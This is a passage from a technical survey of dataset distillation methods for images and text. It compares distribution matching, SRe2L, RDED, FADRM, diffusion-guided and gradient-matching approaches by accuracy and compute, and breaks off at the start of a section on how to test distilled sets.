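$$\min_{\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{\vartheta,\omega}\sum_{c}\Big\|\frac{1}{|\mathcal T_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal T_c}\psi_\vartheta(A(x,\omega))-\frac{1}{|\mathcal S_c|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S_c}\psi_\vartheta(A(s,\omega))\Big\|^2$$

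Here $\mathcal T_c$ and $\mathcal S_c$ are the real and synthetic images of class $c$, $\psi_\vartheta$ is a network with random weights $\vartheta$ that turns an image into features, and $A(\cdot,\omega)$ is the shared random augmentation from DSA. Each round draws a new random network, takes 256 real images and all the synthetic images from each class, computes the two averages for each class, and updates the synthetic pixels to bring those averages closer together. Zhao and Bilen ran 20,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet-1K. The update needs only first derivatives, and the only setting to tune is the learning rate for the synthetic images.

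The classes don't interact, so different machines can work on different classes. Because the networks are random, several parties distilling together can reduce traffic by sharing a random seed and rebuilding the networks from it. Averages over many records are also easier to analyse for privacy than trained weights.

To explain why an untrained network gives useful features, Zhao and Bilen cite earlier findings that random networks roughly preserve distances, so images of the same class tend to stay closer together than images of different classes. Each random network gives a weak description of an image, and many of them together give a fuller one. The nonlinear layers are essential because if $\psi$ were linear, a single image equal to the class average would satisfy the objective perfectly, and the method would offer nothing beyond the averaged images used as a baseline in 2018.

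To test the choice of random networks, they trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, grouped them by accuracy, and distilled with each group. At 10 images per class, networks with 40–50% accuracy produced the best synthetic sets, which gave 51.1% accuracy, against 48.9% for random networks. At 50 images per class, no group beat random networks, which gave 63.0%, and the best-trained networks gave only 60.0%. Random networks are the sensible default because they need no training.

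At the last layer, the objective amounts to gradient matching without the weighting by prediction error, so every image counts equally.

### What distribution matching achieved

With hard labels on CIFAR-10, distribution matching trailed DSA at small budgets (26.0% against 28.8% at 1 image per class, 48.9% against 52.1% at 10) and beat it at 50 (63.0% against 60.6%). It took less than 20 minutes to reach the accuracy DSA reached in 15 hours. Zhao and Bilen suggest that DSA's short inner loop can fit a network well to a few images but only roughly to many. At 1,250 images per class, a quarter of the dataset, distribution matching reached 80.8%, against 84.8% for the full data. By then its lead over random real images had narrowed. The synthetic images start as real ones, and the average of many random images is already close to the class average, so optimization can improve them only a little.

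Distribution matching also needed little enough computation to run on ImageNet-1K, at 64 by 64 pixels. Ten GTX 1080 GPUs made the sets of 1, 10 and 50 images per class in 28 hours. Networks trained on these sets with hard labels reached 1.3%, 5.7% and 11.4% accuracy, against 0.5%, 1.9% and 7.5% for random real images. But the random-image baseline depends heavily on the training recipe. In the later TESLA experiments, random real images at the same resolution and 50 per class scored about 15%, above distribution matching's 11.4%.

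The images worked better than DSA's for training other networks. A ResNet-18 reached 57.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on 50 images per class made with the ConvNet, compared with 47.3% for DSA's images. When the images were made with a ResNet-18 instead, a ResNet-18 trained on them reached only 52.2%.

Distilling each class independently is useful for continual learning, because the stored images of old classes remain as good as before when new classes are added. With a memory of 20 images per class on CIFAR-100, distribution matching reached a final accuracy of 34.4% when the classes arrived in 5 groups and 34.6% when they arrived in 10. DSA's accuracy fell from 31.7% with 5 groups to 30.5% with 10.

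The results for architecture search were mixed. On the 720 ConvNet variants, distribution matching had the highest rank correlation with full training (0.76, against 0.68 for DSA and −0.04 for random real images), but its top-ranked design reached 82.8% after full training, while the design chosen using random real images reached 84.0%. Zhao and Bilen computed each correlation only over the method's own top 5% of designs, so a method can have a high correlation even if the best designs are missing from that group.

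### Comparing more than averages

Two groups of images can have the same average features and still be very different. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the real images in a class, perhaps those taken indoors, and +1 for the other half, taken outdoors. Two synthetic images with the value 0 match the average exactly, so the loss is zero, but neither resembles any real image in this feature.

*M3D* (2023) blames this focus on averages, the first moment of the distribution, for distribution matching's lower accuracy compared with methods that optimize the result of training. Its remedy is to compare all the moments by applying a kernel $k$ to the features. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* gives the general form of this distance, called maximum mean discrepancy:

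$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,s)]+\mathbb E[k(s,s')]$$

where $x,x'$ are real and $s,s'$ synthetic. With the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2}$, the example gives $0.51-0.74+1=0.77$, so the two groups no longer look identical. For a suitable kernel, this distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

*Dataset Distillation with Neural Characteristic Function* (2025) replaces the fixed kernel with a distance that is learned along the way. The characteristic function of a distribution is

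$$\Phi(t)=\mathbb E\big[e^{\,i\,t\cdot z}\big]$$

where $z$ is a feature vector and $t$ a vector of frequencies. Two distributions are identical exactly when their characteristic functions agree at every $t$. In the example, the real images have $\Phi(t)=\cos t$ and the synthetic ones have $\Phi(t)=1$. The slope at $t=0$ encodes the average, and both slopes are zero there, which is all that plain distribution matching checks. At $t=\pi$ the functions differ by 2. With thousands of features there are far too many frequencies to check, so the method trains a network to pick those at which the real and synthetic sets differ most, while the images change to reduce the difference:

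$$\min_{\mathcal S}\;\max_{q}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim q}\,\big|\Phi_{\mathcal T}(t)-\Phi_{\mathcal S}(t)\big|$$

Here $q$ is the network's distribution over frequencies. This brings back an alternating optimization, but over frequencies instead of a classifier's weights.

Another criticism, made in *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023), is that randomly initialized networks don't meet the conditions under which maximum mean discrepancy is a valid distance. The paper's method also splits and enlarges the synthetic images as IDC does, so every stored image contributes several feature vectors to the average. It reaches 67.5% on CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class, 4.5 points above the original. Zhao and Bilen found no gain from trained networks at that size, so the splitting may account for much of the improvement.

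*TGDD* takes its features from successive stages of an expert's training, because a real network's features change as it trains. It also adds a penalty when the synthetic images of different classes overlap, which the original objective lacks because it treats each class separately. The paper reports gains of up to 5.0% on high-resolution benchmarks. The user has to train an expert first, so the method loses the original's advantage of needing no trained network.

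### SRe2L: storing the dataset in a classifier

Average features still have to come from real images, round after round. Yin, Xing and Shen (2023), in *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel*, removed the real data from the optimization as well. Their method, SRe2L, was the first to distil ImageNet-1K at 224 by 224 pixels, and it has three stages:

1. Squeeze: train an ordinary classifier on the full dataset.
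2. Recover: start from random noise and optimize each synthetic image so that the frozen classifier recognizes it as the intended class and its features have the right statistics.
3. Relabel: run many random crops of each finished image through the classifier and store its output probabilities as soft labels.

The statistics in the second stage come from batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel of features by its mean and variance. While a network trains, these layers keep a running record of both numbers, which ends up describing the whole training set. The recovery loss for an image $\tilde x$ of class $y$ is

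$$\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\alpha\sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l(\tilde x)-m_l\|+\|\sigma^2_l(\tilde x)-v_l\|\Big)$$

where $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the recorded mean and variance at layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the same statistics for the current batch of synthetic images. Without the second term, the optimizer could find noise that the classifier labels with great confidence but that has nothing in common with photographs.

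Squeezing takes one full training run, or none if someone has already published a trained classifier. Yin and colleagues used a downloadable ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy. A better classifier doesn't necessarily produce better images. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs produced sets that gave 37.9% accuracy, while one trained for 400 epochs produced sets that gave 23.9%. On ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy produced a set that gave 33.2%, compared with 46.7% for the ResNet-18. Longer training and larger networks seem to make the data harder to recover.

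Recovery takes most of the computation. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, it takes about 2.1 seconds per image and 9 GB of memory, which comes to six hours for 10 images per class and 29 hours for 50. Memory use doesn't grow with the size of the original dataset, because recovery uses only the trained classifier. Updating a random crop at each step instead of the whole image raised accuracy from 40.4% to 46.7%. Crops spread small recognizable details, such as several shark bodies, over the whole picture. Penalizing rough images, which usually makes synthetic pictures look more natural, cut accuracy to about 23%.

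Relabelling needs only forward passes through the classifier, but the labels take up a lot of space. The student trains for 300 epochs and sees a new crop of every image in each epoch. Each crop has its own 1,000 probabilities. At 50 images per class, that is 15 billion numbers, or 30 GB at two bytes each. The images would take about 5 GB if they compress as well as the originals. Yin and colleagues list the extra storage as a limitation.

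At 50 images per class, SRe2L with soft labels reached 46.8% accuracy with a ResNet-18 student and 60.8% with a ResNet-101. Training a student for 300 epochs on these 50,000 images processes 15 million images, about 13% of the 115 million processed in the 90-epoch run that produced the classifier. At 200 images per class, the share rises to 52% and a ResNet-18 student reaches 57.0%, still well below the classifier's 69.8%.

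Every stage loses information. The classifier keeps little beyond what separates the classes. The recorded statistics for a ResNet-18 are only 9,600 numbers summarizing 1.28 million photographs, and they describe all the classes together, so matching them gives the optimizer no information about how the images within one class vary. *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that SRe2L's images lacked diversity for this reason. The soft labels then restore some of what the classifier learned, and controlled tests are needed to measure how much they contribute to the final accuracy.

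SRe2L also performs poorly in some settings. With one image per class on ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18 student scored 0.1%, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 23.5% at 10 images per class, against 40.1% for trajectory matching, though it scored higher than trajectory matching at 50. It also needs batch normalization, which vision transformers lack. Yin and colleagues built a transformer with batch normalization layers, but a ResNet-18 trained on the set distilled from it reached only 24.7%.

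### RDED: assembling crops of real photographs

Sun and colleagues' method, RDED, avoids the losses of recovering images from a classifier by cutting up real photographs instead. For each class, they take 300 random real images and cut several crops from each. A pretrained classifier scores every crop by its loss on the true label, and a low loss counts as realistic. They keep the best crop of each photograph, then the best 40 of those for a budget of 10 images per class. They shrink these crops to 112 by 112 pixels and combine each group of four into one 224-by-224 image. The classifier then gives each crop its own soft label.

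RDED creates distilled images without optimizing their pixels. It takes 0.04 seconds per image and 1.6 GB of memory, so producing 10 images per class for ImageNet-1K takes about seven minutes on one RTX 4090. A ResNet-18 trained on these images with soft labels reached 42.0% top-1 accuracy, about twice what SRe2L achieved with the same number of images.

RDED loses information through selection and shrinking. It considers only about a quarter of each class's photographs, and its score favours crops the classifier finds easy. Sun and colleagues found that with only 40 photographs per class to choose from, the selection is effectively random and accuracy drops sharply, while with many more than 300, the top-scoring crops start to look alike. Four crops per image worked best, because more crops add variety but make each one blurrier.

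With one image per class, RDED reached 6.6% on ImageNet-1K, below TESLA. On CIFAR-10 with the ConvNet, it reached 50.2% at 10 images per class, well below trajectory matching's 65.3%, because a 32-by-32 image has little background to cut away. An RDED set is strictly a coreset, made of crops of real images with a teacher's labels, so it is unsuitable for confidential records.

### EDC and FADRM+: optimizing from real photographs

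Later decoupled methods combine the two approaches by starting from real photographs and optimizing them. According to *A Large-Scale Study on Video Action Dataset Condensation* (2024), EDC compares statistics across many layers of several classifiers so the images don't depend on the peculiarities of any one classifier. Starting from real images speeds up convergence, but EDC still needs nearly 70 hours on an RTX 4090 for 50 images per class. At 10 images per class, a ResNet-18 trained on EDC's images with soft labels reaches 48.6% accuracy.

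Starting from real images doesn't keep their detail in place. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *FADRM*, measured the information in the images during optimization, using the entropy of their features, and found that it rose at first and then fell as fine local detail disappeared. They also prove an upper limit on how much a set $\mathcal C$ recovered from a frozen classifier can reveal about the original dataset $\mathcal O$:

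$$I(\mathcal C;\mathcal O)\le|\mathcal C|\,H(f_\theta)$$

$I$ is the mutual information and $H(f_\theta)$ is the largest entropy of the classifier's prediction for any real image, so a very confident classifier passes on little information. Taken literally, the limit is severe, since a prediction over 1,000 classes has at most about 10 bits of entropy. But the measured rise and fall is better evidence of information loss than the theorem, because the optimizer also uses the recorded statistics and the gradients through all the weights, which depend on the data too.

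Their remedy, FADRM, keeps mixing the original photograph back in. It divides the optimization into segments, and after each segment except the last it replaces the image with a blend:

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\alpha\,\tilde x+(1-\alpha)\,P$$

where $P$ is the real image or group of crops that the process started from. A small $\alpha$ keeps more real detail and a large one keeps more of what the optimizer added. A final stretch of pure optimization smooths out the blend.

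FADRM also saves computation. Doing most of the classifier's arithmetic at half precision cuts time and memory by about half. Part of the optimization runs on smaller images, since the work of a convolution grows with the number of pixels. With three blends and images at half the width and height in alternate segments, the work falls to

$$1-\tfrac14\times2\times\big(1-\tfrac14\big)=62.5\%$$

of what it would be at full size.

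At 10 images per class, a ResNet-18 student trained with soft labels reached 47.7% accuracy with FADRM, which uses a single classifier, and 50.0% with FADRM+, which uses several. FADRM beat RDED, which simply cuts up photographs, by 5.7 points, roughly the gain from adding optimization. Like RDED, FADRM leaves real pixels in the finished set.

### Fine-tuned image generators

An image generator offers another way to avoid optimizing pixels. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. An encoder first compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent $z_0$. Training adds noise to the latent,

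$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step $t$ increases. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, for instance, the result is 0.8 times the latent plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$, the step and the class. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little at a time, and decodes the final latent into pixels.

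A generator trained this way aims for realistic images, and ten realistic images of a class may all show the same typical view. Minimax, a method that fine-tunes a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model built on the transformer architecture), adds two goals. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* writes them in terms of $\hat z$, the latent that the model is currently generating:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{z_r\in\mathcal M_r}\cos(\hat z,z_r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\,\max_{z_g\in\mathcal M_d}\cos(\hat z,z_g)$$

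$\mathcal M_r$ stores real latents and $\mathcal M_d$ stores generated ones. If a new image has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to three real images, the first goal is to raise the 0.3. If it has similarities of 0.95 and 0.6 to two earlier generated images, the second goal is to lower the 0.95. The first goal alone would draw every image towards the centre of the class, and the second counteracts this by pushing the images apart.

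*Difficulty-guided Sampling* finds that the images from Minimax still differ from the real data in how hard they are to classify. It therefore generates a larger pool of images and samples from it to match the real data's mix of easy and hard images.

D4M, as Tan and Slade describe it, clusters the latents of the real images and passes the cluster centres through a diffusion model to obtain images. It generates images without backpropagation, and its memory use does not depend on the number of images per class. Tan and Slade criticize it for treating all centres as equally important. Suppose a class has 100 latents, with 90 at 0 and 10 at 10. Their average is 1, but the average of the two cluster centres is 5. Weighting each centre by its share of the images, 0.9 and 0.1, restores the average of 1. Their method, DDOQ, uses these weights when training the student and outperforms D4M with the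 same diffusion model.

They also prove that a set of $K$ weighted centres approaches the real data distribution as $K$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the latent space. The guarantee is weak for small sets. Even with $d=10$, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many images, and practical latent spaces have far more dimensions.

VLCP fine-tunes a diffusion model and also uses text about each class. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) groups it with Minimax and D4M as methods that train or fine-tune a generator, and notes that this often takes substantial computation.

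### Guided sampling without fine-tuning

MGD3 leaves the generator as it is and steers each image while it forms. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Supervised Representation-Guided Generative Dataset Distillation*, it clusters the real latents of each class into as many groups as there are images to make, and assigns one group centre $m$ to each image. At each of the earlier denoising steps, the sampler estimates the finished latent $\hat z_0$ and adds a correction:

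$$g=-\lambda\,\sigma_t\,(\hat z_0-m)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step. If one number in the estimate is 2, its target is 5 and $\lambda\sigma_t$ is 0.1, the correction is +0.3. Different images head for different centres, so together they cover more of the class. MGD3 switches the correction off partway through denoising to avoid artifacts, and the generator fills in the final detail unguided.

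ManifoldGD also guides the denoising steps without any training, and steers the samples towards regions of the data estimated to be more informative. Li and colleagues point out that the clusters in MGD3 reflect how the generator represents images, which may not be what a classifier needs to tell two classes apart. The same limit applies to any guidance based on the generator's latents.

Both methods avoid fine-tuning, and when the user wants a larger set, they only have to repeat the clustering before generating images. But each image needs its own run through the denoising steps, so construction time grows in proportion to the number of images per class, as Mittal and colleagues measured. Choosing a coreset takes about the same time whatever its size, and in their tests the leading distilled sets did no better than well-chosen real images.

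All of these methods depend on a generator already trained on the full dataset. For ImageNet, this is often DiT-XL/2, a large diffusion transformer. "Training-free" means only that distillation adds no further training. Training such a generator takes far more computation than training a classifier, though others have already done it for ImageNet. A laboratory with its own collection of scans would have to train one first, and Mittal and colleagues warn that this can make the approach infeasible. A trained generator can also produce unlimited new images, so a small fixed set is mainly useful to people who don't have the generator or lack the resources to run it.

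### Choosing a method

Most choices of method depend mainly on which models already exist for the dataset and whether the distilled set may contain real image crops. The times below are for ImageNet-1K unless the table names another dataset, and they exclude the pretraining in the last column.

| Image size | Images per class | Method | Hardware and time | Must be pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
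| 32×32 | 1–10 | Random-window unrolling | one GPU with room for about 40 unrolled steps | nothing |
| 32×32 | 50 or more | DATM | up to four 80 GB GPUs | expert networks |
| 32×32 or 64×64 | 10 or more, on a small GPU | Distribution matching | under 20 minutes for 50 per class on CIFAR-10 | nothing |
| 64×64, 1,000 classes | 1 | TESLA | about 14 GB | expert networks |
| 224×224 | 10–50, real crops allowed | RDED | 1.6 GB, 7 minutes for 10 per class | a classifier |
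| 224×224 | 10–200, starting from noise | SRe2L | 9 GB, 6 hours for 10 per class | a classifier with batch normalization |
| 224×224 | 10, highest accuracy with soft labels, real crops allowed | FADRM+ | one RTX 4090 | several classifiers |
| 224×224 | several different sizes | MGD3 | a GPU that can run the generator, with time proportional to set size | a generator, and a classifier if the student uses soft labels |

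## Distilling text, and distilling for pretrained models

Most of the methods so far learn an image by changing numbers in small steps, but text can't be changed this way. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table, and the rest of the network uses only those numbers. Backpropagation can compute how the loss depends on the embedding of "dull", but a step in that direction ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "dull" again if the step was small, and may give a token unrelated to the sentence if the step was large. Searching through all possible texts is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

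### Learning embeddings directly

*Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), by Sucholutsky and Schonlau, avoided the problem by learning synthetic sentences as vectors and never converting them back to words. They replaced each word of the real sentences with its vector from GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and padded or cut each sentence to a fixed length. This made each sentence a grid of numbers much like a one-channel image, so the image methods applied. They looked up the real sentences nearest to the synthetic ones only to inspect the results.

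A set like this works only for models that share the embedding table. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* that embeddings learned with the language model BERT cannot be used to fine-tune RoBERTa, a closely related model. People can't read the set either.

Neither limit matters to someone who wants to adapt one particular model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, start from the embeddings of real web text and keep the original next tokens as the prediction targets. They calculate the weight update that training on these embeddings would cause, and adjust the embeddings so that this update lowers the loss on a reference set of real text as steeply as possible. They cap the size of the update, because otherwise the optimizer could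 improve the objective just by making the update larger. They then fine-tune the model on the embeddings with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

After fine-tuning on 50 sequences of learned embeddings, each 2,048 tokens long, Llama-3.2-1B scored 46.46% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 45.79% without fine-tuning and 45.91% after fine-tuning on the 50 real sequences that the embeddings started from. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, so the 0.55-point gain over real text is weak evidence of an improvement. The learned embeddings also gave higher scores than the real text on four of the other five benchmarks, by at most 1.2 points.

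This model represents each token with 2,048 embedding values, so the 50 sequences take up about 420 MB at two bytes per value, roughly a thousand times as much as the same sequences stored as token numbers.

### Rounding to the nearest words

Moving a distilled set between models requires turning its embeddings back into words. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching*, limit the error this introduces by learning only a small part of each example. They select 5% of an instruction-tuning dataset (written requests paired with good answers) and put two learned vectors in front of each selected text. They train the vectors by trajectory matching, with an extra penalty that keeps each one close to a real token's embedding. For a model with a different embedding table, they replace each vector with the nearest token. In front of one negative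 product review, the nearest token to a learned vector was "disaster".

They learned the vectors with OPT-1.3B and tested the rounded tokens on Llama-2-7B. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy was 66.8% without tuning, 75.6% with the selected texts alone, 76.1% with the extra tokens added, and 79.0% with the full data. On MMLU the extra tokens added 0.1 points. Nearly all the improvement came from selecting good real examples.

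Training the experts and distilling took about 64 hours on eight GPUs, and tuning on the distilled data took 15 minutes. If tuning time grows in proportion to the data, tuning on the full dataset would take about five hours, so the method saves compute only after about 14 tuning runs. Using the selected texts alone saves nearly as much per run, starting with the first.

### Letting a language model choose the words

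A language model can supply the fluency that rounding destroys. In *DiLM* (2024), Maekawa and colleagues optimize the weights of a text generator instead of the text itself, because weights can change in small steps. They first train the generator to imitate the real dataset. Then they fine-tune it to write examples whose gradients match those of real examples, backpropagating the matching error through the probabilities it assigned to its own sentences. Finally, they generate many more examples than they need and use clustering to choose a representative subset. The resulting sets are ordinary text, so any model can train on them. According to *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, they used GPT-2 as the generator and BERT to compute the gradients, and the sets beat coresets on sentence-classification tasks.

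Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, do without a separate generator. Their method, GRADMM, keeps two copies of each synthetic text. The free copy $X$ can be any embeddings, and the legal copy $Z$ must consist of real tokens. Each of 30 rounds has three steps:

1. Take 50 gradient steps on $X$ to minimize $f(X)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|X-Z+\Lambda/\rho\|^2$. The first term is the cosine distance between the synthetic and real gradients of the model's last layer, and the second pulls $X$ towards $Z$.
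2. Replace $Z$ with the tokens closest to $X+\Lambda/\rho$, choosing each from the 200 tokens that the language model finds most likely after the preceding ones.
3. Add $\rho(X-Z)$ to $\Lambda$, which increases the pull wherever the copies still disagree.

They match gradients only at the pretrained weights, whereas the image methods match them all along a training run. If the two gradients differ by $\epsilon$ at the start, fine-tuning moves the weights by at most $\delta$, and a gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of movement, then the gap can never exceed

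$$\epsilon+2\beta\delta$$

because each gradient can shift by $\beta\delta$. Fine-tuning is short and keeps $\delta$ small.

Tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi on five synthetic sentences raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 87.0% on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying movie-review sentences as positive or negative. The best five real sentences gave 76.6%, and 1,000 real sentences gave 91.2%. With 100 sentences, synthetic text was only slightly better than random real text, at 90.0% against 89.7%. Fluency affected accuracy, which fell from 90.0% to 80.8% when the nearest token was chosen from the whole vocabulary. The synthetic text is readable but odd. One negative example describes a film's action as "not impressive enough to keep me away from the action center".

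Twenty sentences made with Phi also worked on other models, though unevenly. On SST-2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 89.4% with them and 88.4% with random real sentences, while OPT-1.3B reached 87.0% with the Phi sentences and 88.7% with the real ones.

GRADMM needs labels, but Pakdamansavoji and colleagues do without them. They sort the real texts into groups, using clustering or existing metadata, and for each group find the 100 tokens that a frozen model predicts much more often after its texts than after texts in general. Those tokens, weighted by probability, replace the label. Distilling 50 IMDB film reviews into five gave 89.5%, against 72.1% for the best real subset of five. Much of that gap is probably luck, since in another of their experiments five reviews drawn at random from 1,000 gave 87.9%, against 90.9% for distilling the 1,000 into five. Averaged over five datasets, the advantage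 in that experiment was larger, 80.9% against 66.6%. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, however, the method stayed near 57%, while GRADMM with labels passed 77%.

The review of text distillation also describes UniDetox, which instead aims to make language models less toxic. It generates text to which an ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than a copy of that model trained on toxic writing does. Fine-tuning on text generated this way with GPT-2 XL made several larger models less toxic, including OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

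### From fine-tuning to frozen models

Distillation is easier with a pretrained image model for the same reason: the model has little left to learn. Besides the PASCAL-VOC result described earlier, Wang and colleagues (2018) adapted an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to classify 200 bird species using one synthetic image per species. It reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% using the full data and 7.1% using random real images.

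These images suited one exact set of pretrained weights. When Wang and colleagues adapted networks pretrained on house numbers to handwritten digits, 100 synthetic images gave 96.2% accuracy if the researchers knew the weights in advance. If they knew only how the networks had been pretrained, accuracy was 85.2%, no better than with selected real images.

Many users now download a large pretrained vision model, such as DINO-v2 or CLIP, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on its features. This practice removes this uncertainty, because everyone who downloads the same model has identical weights. The usual mid-sized version has about 86 million weights, and a linear classifier for ImageNet-1K adds only 768,000 (768 features × 1,000 classes).

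Cazenavette and two co-authors tested four such models in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, the gradient-matching study described earlier. Their distilled images reached 75% with DINO-v2 on ImageNet-1K. One random photograph per class gave 50.3%, and the photograph closest to the class average gave 69.5%. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network from scratch, one random image per class gave 1.1%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the pretrained features, and distillation adds 5.5 points over the photograph closest to the class average.

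### Why a linear classifier is easier to teach

As noted earlier, a linear classifier whose weights start near zero scores all $C$ classes almost equally, so its gradient depends mainly on average features. In *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, Xia, Du and colleagues give the form for balanced classes. The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is

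$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_c}=\frac{C-1}{C^2}\,\big(\mu_{\text{other}}-\mu_c\big)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ that of all other classes. Take two classes and one feature, which averages 3 for cats and 1 for dogs. The gradient for the cat weight is $\frac14(1-3)=-0.5$. One synthetic cat with feature 3 and one synthetic dog with feature 1 produce exactly the same gradient, however many real images went into the averages.

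The averages only need to be computed once. Matching them directly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet took 18 minutes and 16 GB of memory, compared with 80 minutes and 165 GB for gradient matching, with similar accuracy. But Cazenavette and his co-authors specify starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, not 0.01. That would push the class probabilities well away from $1/C$, so the formula may describe their method only roughly.

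*Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the trained classifier in closed form by ridge regression, as KIP and FRePo do. Because the pretrained model is frozen, its features are the same ones the user will train on, so the method needs neither KIP's infinitely wide network nor FRePo's pool of changing networks. Chen and colleagues' one-point-per-class theorem would apply fully here if every possible feature vector came from some image.

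Each round solves for the classifier, tests it on four real images per class, and changes the synthetic pixels to lower the test loss. The test loss is cross-entropy, which rewards ranking the right class first. Using squared error instead, as KIP does, lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points on the 100-class subset. The method reached 75.6% accuracy with DINO-v2 on ImageNet-1K. On the 100-class subset, it ran about 14 times faster than gradient matching and used less than an eighth of the memory.

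### How close real images come

Li and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-1K using DINO-v2 and a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Their own method clusters the real images by their DINO-v2 features and steers a diffusion model towards the cluster centres. A dash marks a method that ran out of memory, and the one-image figures for the two pixel-optimizing methods come from the original papers.

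| Training images | 1 per class | 5 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Real images nearest the cluster centres | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| Gradient matching | 75.0% | – |
| Closed-form solution | 75.6% | – |
| Guided diffusion | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| Full data | 83.0% | 83.0% |

At five images per class, the best distilled set scores 1.1 points higher than real photographs that anyone can select with the frozen model. On the 100-class subset at one image per class, Peng and colleagues found that K-Center selection beat their method with DINO-v2, 90.2% to 89.2%, but lost with the other three models. Distillation has a clearer advantage when classes look alike. On 120 dog breeds, Cazenavette and his co-authors got 83.0% with one synthetic image per breed, 73.0% with the most typical photograph of each breed, and 88.6% with the full data.

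The images also lose much of their advantage when used with a different frozen model from the one used to distill them. On ImageNet-1K, a CLIP classifier scored 63.0% when trained on images distilled using CLIP and 54.1% when trained on images distilled using DINO-v2. Training on the most typical real photographs, chosen with CLIP, gave 53.9%.

### Large language models

The evidence for language models covers short fine-tuning runs. The largest gains are in sorting short texts into a few categories, which the pretrained model can already partly do. Phi could sort most SST-2 sentences before seeing any examples, so five sentences mainly had to teach it how to answer. At the end of 2025, the review of text distillation found no method that had used a model above 1.5 billion parameters to distill data. Zhang and colleagues have since used models of up to 32 billion, but their method produces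 embeddings for one model, and its gains over real text in the 1-billion-parameter tests were around a point or less.

None of these studies trains a language model from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave pretraining out. Distilling data for pretraining is likely to be much harder, because the weights move far from where they started, so a gradient match at one point guarantees little. A pretraining set also has to supply facts and vocabulary that a model being fine-tuned already has. The results also don't show that a handful of distilled examples can teach long-form writing or a new body of knowledge.

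### Training on a larger model's outputs

People who work on language models often use "distillation" to mean training a smaller model on examples or answers written by a larger one. This is a form of model distillation, not dataset distillation. The larger model writes text that it assigns high probability, and nothing checks whether training on that text has the same effect as training on some original dataset, which may not exist. There is also no size budget, so a developer who wants a better small model can generate more text.

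In GRADMM's experiments, Phi reached 73.2% accuracy on SST-2 when trained on five sentences that a language model wrote on request, with no matching objective, and 87.0% when trained on five distilled sentences. With 100 sentences, the figures were 88.0% and 90.0%. The matching objective helps most when the set is tiny. People normally generate far more than 100 examples, so we can infer little from this comparison about the usual practice.

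Some uses of dataset distillation resemble ordinary data generation. DiLM generates text with a language model, but it counts as dataset distillation because it trains that model to match gradients and then selects a fixed number of examples. Nguyen and colleagues also used GRADMM to enlarge a dataset, turning as few as five real examples into 100 synthetic ones, which improved accuracy by up to 32.4 points over training on the real examples alone. In that case, only the matching objective distinguishes the result from ordinary generated data.

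## Testing a distilled set

The accuracy of a network trained on a distilled set depends on the images, their labels, the training recipe and the network itself. Papers on large image collections usually report one accuracy figure that combines all four effects, and for years few of them also trained on ordinary photographs with the same recipe for comparison. Since 2024 several teams have done so, and on ImageNet-1K most of the reported gains came from the labels and the recipe.

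### The procedure

1. Fix the budget. Count bytes as well as images per class, including the labels and any model the user needs to produce them.
2. Make two rivals of the same size from real images: a random subset and a strong coreset.
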